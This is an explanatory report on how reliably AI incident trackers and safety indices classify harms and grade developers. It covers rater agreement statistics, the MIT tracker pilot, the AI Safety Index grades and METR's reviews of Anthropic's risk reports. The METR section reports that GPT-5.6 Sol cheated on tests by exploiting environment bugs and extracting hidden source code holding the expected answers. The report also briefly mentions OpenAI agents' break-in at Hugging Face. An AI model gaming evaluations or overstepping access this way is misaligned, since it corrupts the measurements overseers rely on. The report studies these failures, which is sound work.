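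Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both raters had said "severe" in 40 cases and "not severe" in 40, and had disagreed on the other 20, with 10 in each direction, they would still have agreed 80% of the time. But chance agreement would have been 50%, and kappa would have been 0.60. A kappa from a database of mostly minor incidents is therefore hard to compare with one from a more even collection, so an auditor should publish the full table of labels.

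Researchers also disagree about how high kappa should be. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff's stricter convention is for his own statistic, alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle changing groups of raters. Under it, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

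The choice of convention affects how much a reader should trust a dataset. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between two raters on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. Both values count as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but Jiao and colleagues followed Krippendorff and treated every finding about types of failure as provisional.

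### Weighted kappa for ordered categories

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, which is reasonable for unordered categories such as "discrimination", "misinformation" and "malicious use". It is less suitable for severity ratings, because raters who choose 2 and 3 on a four-point scale disagree much less than raters who choose 1 and 4.

Quadratic weighted kappa takes the distance into account. If a scale has k levels, a case that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j gets the weight w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)². The statistic is then

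κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E)

where O is the observed share of cases with each pair of labels, E is the share expected by chance, and the sums run over all possible pairs. On a four-point scale, a disagreement of one level has a weight of 1/9, two levels 4/9 and three levels 1. With only two categories, the formula gives the same result as ordinary kappa.

Weighting can change kappa considerably. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used a four-point scale to rate how ready 20 methods of governing AI systems were for use, and a second rater independently rated seven of them. The two raters agreed on five and were one point apart on the other two. Unweighted kappa was 0.53 and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.74. Ansari had specified the weighted version in advance and reported both, which is good practice because an auditor who chooses the statistic after seeing the results can pick the more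 flattering one.

A disagreement of one level can still have large consequences. The EU AI Act's risk levels are minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Weighted kappa treats a confusion between "limited" and "high" as mild because they are adjacent, but high-risk systems face much heavier regulation than limited-risk systems, which have only light transparency duties. If a label triggers legal duties, readers need to know how often raters chose exactly the same level, as well as the weighted figure.

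### The MIT tracker's pilot study

The most informative test of an AI incident monitor is the pilot MIT published in June 2026 for its AI Incident Tracker. Language models produce the tracker's labels, so MIT tested whether they could classify incidents as consistently as experts.

MIT compared eight models' classifications of 10 incidents with labels agreed on by two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research. It chose one incident from each of its seven domains of risk and one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and could not use outside knowledge. They separately read the raw reports and classified every incident under five taxonomies, then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. Four of the models came from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using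 at the time), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and one each from OpenAI (GPT 5.2) and Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5).

The reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the EU risk level and only 0.31 for severity of harm. MIT attributed this to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement. The agreement between the two reviewers then served as the baseline for the models:

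| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | How the models compared with the baseline, using the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, for ten types of harm | 100 | Several models met or exceeded it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse; four of the eight had a kappa below zero |
| Cause: three ratings, including intent and timing | 30 | All eight exceeded it comfortably |
| Domain of risk: seven categories | 10 | Most were close to it |
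| Subdomain: 24 categories | 10 | Some fell short, by about one incident |

The four models that scored below zero on the EU risk level were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. MIT suspected that the models had trouble telling the levels' definitions apart. It asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

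MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its rating. Average self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. With a model at the lower end of that range, some of an incident's labels may depend on which run the auditor keeps.

The pilot is too small to show which model is best. Two reviewers and 10 incidents give a very rough baseline, and changing one label moves exact agreement by 10 percentage points on most of the taxonomies. The 100 severity ratings are less informative than they appear because they all come from the same 10 incidents. More importantly, MIT revised the prompt using the same incidents on which it then scored the models, so the final result could partly reflect a prompt that fits those incidents unusually well. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

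The human baseline is also easier to beat than it seems, because MIT compared the two reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. Each reviewer probably agreed with the consensus more than with the other reviewer, since both helped write it. A model that "exceeds the human baseline" may therefore be less reliable than either reviewer.

The consistency of the tracker's labels matters because researchers already use them as data. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed an export from 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents and 44,940 severity ratings. They used the ratings to identify types of harm that might deserve closer attention when governments and companies set priorities. According to the tracker's website, its labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each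 other, and MIT tells users to treat trends as indicative. The kappa of 0.31 between the experts is a good reason to heed that caution, at least for severity.

Raters have agreed more on narrower questions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked people and a language model whether incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving a self-driving vehicle. They call the exercise a sanity check. Average kappa between human raters was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for one about chatbots and self-harm. Average kappa between the model and the humans was 0.69 and 0.81, respectively. But only three people rated the vehicle incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents, and one perfect match between the model and a person may have occurred because that person had seen the model's labels.

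Documents may be easier to rate consistently than harms, which is encouraging for auditors who grade developers on what they publish. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports on how developers and outsiders had evaluated AI models. In 390 pairs of ratings, the scores matched exactly 85% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later reports.

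### Spot-checks and double annotation

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, describes an earlier and less formal check of the software behind the MIT tracker. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off. The differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones.

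Spot-checks take little effort and help find faults. Mylius found, for example, that commentary in news reports contributed to misclassifications, so he had the model rate severity in a separate step from a structured list of the reported harms alone. The tool also saves a short justification for each decision, so a person can trace an error to its source. But the 20% figure is a rough estimate. Mylius called the investigation preliminary, and a comparison with one human cannot show how often two humans would have differed.

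Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used people at every stage. Two annotators classified each incident independently, other staff reviewed their work, and CSET gave a random sample of the annotations a final quality check before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which describes this process, still warns that mistakes happen and invites readers to report them.

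This procedure should catch many slips, but it is much slower than using a language model, and readers can't tell from the final labels which incidents the annotators first disagreed about, or how often they disagreed. Auditors who use two annotators should publish both original sets of labels along with the agreed one. The AI Incident Database lists CSET's later codebook as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, a name that suggests the database stores each annotator's labels separately. If so, outsiders could calculate the agreement themselves.

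### Why raters disagree

A low kappa shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Raters may disagree because the rule is vague, the evidence is thin or someone was careless, and each problem needs a different remedy. The pattern of disagreement usually helps identify the cause. A vague rule leads to disputes over the same category boundary whoever is rating, thin evidence leads to disputes over cases with short or contradictory reports, and a careless rater disagrees with everyone else.

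Jiao and colleagues' data suggest that the rules were vague. Raters agreed least when they had to distinguish improper use from malicious use, or a breach of social norms from a failure to comply with governance rules. More careful reading would not help much if the codebook doesn't explain where one category ends and the next begins.

The remedy is to test the codebook on a sample, discuss the disagreements and rewrite the rules before labelling everything else. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters tested a draft codebook on about a fifth of 156 technical incidents and refined it. Five engineers then used the refined version to label the incidents. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again as a check, kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). These incidents were engineering failures with fairly concrete causes, so raters would probably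 agree less when using a codebook for harm to democracy.

Raters sometimes lack the facts they need to classify an incident, and rewriting the codebook cannot supply them. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%) because the reports did not support one. If raters have to choose a category anyway, they will guess, and their guesses will differ. CSET instead let annotators answer "unclear". In its first set of labels, they gave that answer for 44 of the 100 incidents when asked whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred. Under CSET's later codebook, annotators should record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it, and mark "unsure" if accounts conflict.

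Auditors can also use disagreement to flag cases with weak evidence. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models separately classified 6,639 incidents, and the researchers used the level of agreement as a signal of confidence. Most incidents came from technical security advisories, but 342 came from news-style summaries, for which the researchers considered their measurements weaker. Someone counting incidents could report totals with and without the disputed cases.

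A default rule keeps decisions consistent when an auditor is unsure but still has to decide. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines three incident databases, uses a language model to judge whether two records describe the same event. If the match is uncertain, the model must keep the records separate, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. The rule probably makes the total too high, but readers know the direction of the error.

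Carelessness is easier to fix. A second rater or a random check will catch many slips, and an auditor can retrain or replace a rater who keeps differing from the others. Some mistakes that look careless come from a lack of training. When three researchers tested the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), they disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. They concluded that raters needed guidelines. The equivalent check for a language model is to run it several times on the same case, as MIT did.

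### When the scoring rule decides the result

The choice of rule can determine the answer even when the rule is clear. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

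METR calculated the result under three rules:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure because the model has not done the task. This understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a way around the test, which may itself be a worrying skill.

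Two raters who applied the same rule to the same logs would get the same figure, but the highest of the three methods' figures is more than 20 times the lowest. If a law set a threshold of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. A few scoring decisions can also change the estimate a lot, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

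METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was right to publish all three figures, because readers who saw only the first would not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

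### Drift and recoding

An auditor's way of classifying cases can also drift over time, so that similar cases from different years get different labels.

CSET's two codebooks treat intent differently. Under the first, annotators marked an incident as "deliberate or expected" if the system had behaved more or less as somebody responsible for it expected. Under the second, they record whether anyone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm. A police force's facial recognition system might work as planned and violate people's civil liberties without anyone intending it to. That incident fits "deliberate or expected" in the first codebook, but annotators using the second would probably answer no. If an analyst combined the two sets of labels, deliberate harm would seem to fall when the codebook changed.

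A new classifier can cause the same problem even if the codebook doesn't change. Suppose a tracker records 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and its old model would label 10% of each year's incidents severe, while its new model would label 15% severe. If the tracker switches models between the two years, severe incidents will appear to rise from 100 to 150, even though only the model changed.

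The remedy is to recode the old cases with the new codebook or classifier. In this example, both years would then have 150 severe incidents, and the false increase would disappear. MIT intends to reclassify all the reports from the AI Incident Database with its updated model and prompts. Mylius saw being able to reclassify old data as one of the main reasons to automate the work. Auditors who rely on people may not have the resources to recode every case, but they can recode a random sample of old cases under both sets of rules and publish the difference. They should also keep the old labels so that other researchers can reproduce earlier findings.

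Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a stable bias affects both periods and largely cancels out. This works only if the method of measurement stays fixed and the sources remain similar, and recoding cannot ensure that the sources do. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each covered many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

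### Why agreement is not validity

Raters can agree perfectly on a rule that measures the wrong thing, as they did at Birch, the hypothetical auditor that counted safety documents. Auditors who rewrite a vague codebook to raise their kappa can easily end up with such a rule, because the features raters agree on most easily may not be the ones that matter.

Raters can also share an error. Two people who read the same inaccurate article may both record the wrong cause. Three language models may agree on a wrong answer because they learned from similar text, and a single model may repeat the same wrong answer every time it is asked. If a model favoured the company that made it, comparing its repeated answers would not reveal the bias.

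To test whether its labels are valid, an auditor needs evidence that does not come from its own raters. For self-driving cars in the United States, it could compare its labels with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports in another part of their study. It is hard to think of a comparable record for harm to democratic norms, so an auditor should make weaker claims about those labels, even if its raters agree closely.

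Agreement between raters does not guarantee validity, as the example of chatbots and self-harm shows. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database and found only two matching incidents for 2024, both suicides. Using OpenAI's published figures and several simplifying assumptions, they estimated that chatbots in the United States had responded badly in about 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm that year. The estimate is rough, but even if it were 100 times too high, there would have been about 24,000 such conversations. Raters could agree completely on the two recorded incidents and still know almost nothing about how common the problem was.

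## Comparability: grading different developers on one scale

A reader who sees a C+ for Anthropic and an F for xAI will expect the two grades to measure the same thing. To make grades comparable, an auditor has to decide which companies to grade, which facts to collect, how much each fact counts and how to treat a company that does not answer. Any of these decisions can change the ranking, even if every rater applies the rules consistently. Comparison is harder when developers write the standards themselves, as they do with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

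### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the July 2026 edition of its index. It used the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, to find developers that had released the most capable models, or had done so before and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in frontier research. Mistral ranked last among these nine companies, but developers that the index did not grade may perform worse.

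The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that developers and outsiders ran on current models.
- Current harms (nine) covers benchmark results, privacy, reported incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers companies' published plans for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (four) covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.
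- Governance and accountability (four) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute emailed its 35-question survey to the nine companies on 20 April, and five replied. For the public evidence, it tried to apply the same search rules to every company and filled gaps in the outside sources it used. For example, AI Lab Watch's record of safety research left out some of the companies, so the institute looked up their research itself. But it could not verify what companies wrote about themselves and had to assume their official reports were truthful.

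The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's C grade doesn't reflect its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's C+ doesn't reflect the three breaches it disclosed at the end of that month. The same cut-off applies to every company, but a buyer who consults the index in December will see grades based on evidence collected by early June.

Seven experts from universities and non-profits then graded the evidence, each in the domains they knew best. They gave each company a letter for a whole domain, from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (worth 0), and were free to decide which indicators mattered most. The institute asked them to grade against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score:

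| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
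| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The numerical scores are more informative than the overall letter grades, which appear to be rounded down. A D- is worth 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute itself gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its written results. If it had rounded each score to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have moved up, and only Mistral would have failed, instead of the three companies that many news stories reported.

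#### What the averages hide

An average can also conceal disagreement. A company that gets two Cs from its reviewers has the same average as one that gets an A and an F, but readers should trust the second result much less. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

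The reviewers disagreed on at least one point. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Reviewers who treat the lack of reports as a gap in the evidence will grade these companies differently from reviewers who treat it as a mildly good sign. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

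Comparisons between editions need similar care. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous index, published in December 2025, added two on major safety incidents and military use, and brought in another reviewer. Between the two editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Both new indicators are in the current-harms domain, so they can't explain changes in the other five domains. Those five are the place to start when judging whether a company really changed, although the new reviewer could have affected any domain he graded.

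### How weights decide the ranking

An auditor who combines several scores into one has to give each a weight, and the weights can determine which developer ranks first. Suppose developer A scores 4 for disclosure, 2 for its safety framework and 1 for harms, where a higher harms score means its products did less damage. Developer B scores 2, 2 and 4. With equal weights, B leads by 8 points to 7, but if disclosure counts double, A leads by 11 to 10.

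| Weights | Developer A | Developer B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.33 | 2.67 | B |
| Disclosure one half, the others one quarter each | 2.75 | 2.50 | A |

Both rows use the same evidence about the two developers. A researcher who needs published information might reasonably choose the second set of weights, and a school choosing a chatbot for children might give harms more than a third of the weight. If an auditor publishes only the totals, both have to accept the auditor's weights.

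The AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally. Anthropic would rank first under almost any other weighting, because it leads five domains and has the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth. Meta's rise to fourth place depends much more on the weights. If current harms counted for half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would both overtake Meta. The institute does not publish exact domain scores, but its letter grades and totals imply that Meta would score between 1.07 and 1.19, Alibaba Cloud between 1.20 and 1.32, and Z.ai between 1.21 and 1.33.

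Equal weights for domains also produce unequal weights for indicators. If reviewers had counted every indicator within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would have made up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators only 1.7%. The reviewers instead chose their own emphasis, so the true weights are unknown and probably differ between reviewers. This discretion lets an expert give one serious failure more weight than several minor successes. But readers cannot replace the reviewers' weights with their own, because the indicators have no separate scores.

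### What to do with missing answers

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, though xAI had replied for earlier editions. An auditor can treat a missing answer as a zero, leave it out of the average or estimate it from other evidence, and these methods can give very different results.

Suppose the earlier example also includes a developer C, which scores 3 for its framework and 3 for harms but has not answered the questions about disclosure. If the auditor counts the blank as a zero, C averages 2.00 and comes last, behind A on 2.33 and B on 2.67. If the auditor leaves the blank out, C averages 3.00 and comes first.

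Leaving unanswered questions out of the average gives companies a reason to skip any question on which they would do badly. Counting them as zeros removes that incentive, but treats a company that may have good unpublished practices as if it had none. The most honest approach is to publish a range. Developer C's average is between 2.00 (if its true disclosure score is 0) and 3.33 (if it is 4), so the auditor cannot say whether C is better or worse than the other two. The auditor should also record why an answer is missing, because a company that refuses to describe its whistleblowing policy may differ from one that has no policy, or from one to which the question does not apply.

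The Future of Life Institute graded the four companies on public evidence, but not answering its survey could still have lowered their grades, because they gave up the chance to earn credit for unpublished practices. Google DeepMind and Meta, by contrast, lack public whistleblowing policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but could still give the reviewers information in their survey responses. Not answering could also count against a company directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing.

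A single indicator out of 37 can matter because some of the margins in the index are tiny. If reviewers had weighted the information-sharing indicators equally, the difference between the best and worst mark for taking part would have changed the overall score by about 0.07 points. That is more than the 0.05 points by which xAI failed, and seven times the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered and came fifth, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and came sixth. The reviewers may well have given the indicator less weight, but a gap of 0.01 still does not show that Z.ai is the safer company.

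Penalising a company for refusing to answer is reasonable in a rating of transparency, but doing so in a rating of safety also assumes that companies with something to hide are less likely to reply. That is often plausible, but companies may also decline because they have few staff, face legal restrictions or object to the rating itself. The institute warns that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. It also gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation, because voluntary public commitments are less common in China.

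### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors had similar trouble with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found correlations between them ranging from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a company could get a good rating from one agency and a poor one from another.

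Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divided the disagreement into three parts. Agencies differ in scope when one includes a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in measurement when they judge the same subject by different facts. One agency might judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits over working conditions. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much a subject should count.

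| Source of disagreement | Share of the difference between ESG ratings | How it could arise with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One auditor judges harm by safety benchmarks, another by lawsuits and incident reports |
| Scope | 38% | One auditor includes military use, another does not |
| Weight | 6% | Two auditors include the same subjects but one gives disclosure twice the weight |

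Weights can reverse a close ranking, as in the example of developers A and B, but they had much less effect on ESG ratings than the choice of what to include and how to measure it. Agencies that agreed on weights would still have disagreed about most companies. The percentages may differ for AI, because ESG agencies rate hundreds of firms in many industries, while the AI Safety Index covers only nine developers.

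A developer's grade depends partly on which evidence auditors count. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than the index's reviewers expected, and OpenAI was among the strongest companies on them. But the reviewers also considered harm in actual use, including lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot had contributed to deaths. They wrote that such evidence lowered the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. OpenAI received a C for current harms. A rating based on benchmarks alone would probably have been higher, even if it too were presented as a measure of current harms.

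Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced its scores on particular subjects. Similarly, a reviewer who already considers Anthropic the most careful company may read an ambiguous policy more generously when Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic's lead in five domains could reflect good practice in all five, some favourable bias, or both. To test this, an auditor could remove company names from some of the evidence and ask other reviewers to grade it, although experts would recognise many of the documents anyway.

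#### Other ratings of AI developers

SaferAI, a research non-profit, analyses and ranks the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its scope is much narrower than that of the AI Safety Index, whose own grades show how much scope can affect a ranking. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it gets a D for safety frameworks while each of them gets a D-, because it has published a framework and they have not. Meta is also closer to Google DeepMind in that domain than it is overall, with a C- against a C. A buyer who saw only a ranking of frameworks could reasonably conclude that xAI was a better choice than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and would miss its F for current harms.

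The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-frameworks domain and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers did the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ratings would be. Differences in scope are unlikely to explain any disagreement, and a more likely cause is how each set of raters interpreted the evidence.

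The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in October 2023, measures how much developers disclose about their models. A developer that publishes a detailed account of a failed safety test could gain points on the index and lose them in a safety rating. The two results would be consistent, but a headline calling one company "better" without specifying what it was better at would be misleading.

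Researchers would need a score for every indicator to determine how much of the disagreement between these ratings comes from scope, measurement or weight. The AI Safety Index's reviewers grade whole domains, so its published results cannot be used for this calculation. Even rough indicator scores would help, and would let buyers apply their own weights.

### Thresholds that each developer writes for itself

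An auditor who rates developers at least applies the same definitions to all of them. But when an auditor judges whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold, the developer has usually defined that threshold. Two companies with equally dangerous models and honest auditors can therefore get different results, with only one found to have crossed its threshold.

The AI Safety Index's reviewers complained that companies rarely express their thresholds in numbers, which leaves outsiders unable to tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. One reviewer criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds, and another found that xAI had useful thresholds but no defined authority to act on them. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind with basing its security levels on work by the research organisation RAND. An outside scale like this makes comparison easier because other companies can measure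 themselves against it too.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on wording. It appears in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is met if Anthropic has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace.

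The second route applies only if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and with what it would expect if AI had not contributed significantly to research. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily improve models twice as fast.

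The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a developer crosses a threshold. Suppose two hypothetical developers, Cedar and Elm, each raised their models' scores on a capability test by 10 points in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Both have promised to tighten security if their pace of improvement doubles. Cedar compares 2026 with 2024 and finds that its pace is 2.4 times as fast, so it has crossed its threshold. Elm compares 2026 with 2025, finds that its pace is only 1.6 times as fast, and changes nothing. A news story that Cedar had "crossed a danger threshold" would make it look like the riskier company, although both made the same progress and only Cedar will tighten its security.

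The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. According to Zinner, the current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow unilaterally. Its own plans for this threshold include recording all critical development work, doing ambitious security research and testing systematically whether its models are aligned. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier commitments to pause. Even if all four companies adopted the same threshold, a reader would still need to check what each had promised to do after crossing it.

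### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful evidence because METR separately judged the size of the risk, the strength of Anthropic's argument and the position of the threshold.

In the first review, from May 2026, METR assessed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

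METR mainly criticized a staff survey on how people at Anthropic used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing response as a negative one. Raters face the same problem when a company leaves part of a questionnaire blank. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

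METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. In its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR anticipated changes to the report but still found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A simple pass or fail grade would have either hidden the weak argument or suggested that the model was dangerous.

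The second review concerned Anthropic's August report and the models it had on 15 July. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic did not believe those models had reached its threshold. In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

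In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. Both conclusions appear in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Zinner writes that METR had seen a private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

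The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean much. A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was less free to show its reasoning in that report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. With so much uncertainty, an auditor cannot honestly place a company firmly on one side of a line at 2. "Plausibly crossed" was a more accurate label than "crossed" or "not crossed".

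Comparisons between METR's own reviews also need care. METR had access to extensive internal data in the investigation that included its November review. But when it reviewed a different section of the same August report, on misaligned behaviour by models, it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe that review as relatively lightweight.

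#### Anthropic's own position

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Within days of METR's review, Anthropic published two judgements that seem to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers one model, while the filing covers future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

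| Date in 2026 | Who judged | What they judged | Conclusion on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Models it had on 15 July | Not believed to have crossed it |
| 5 November | METR | The same models | Plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not considered to have met it, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected future models and overall progress | Met |

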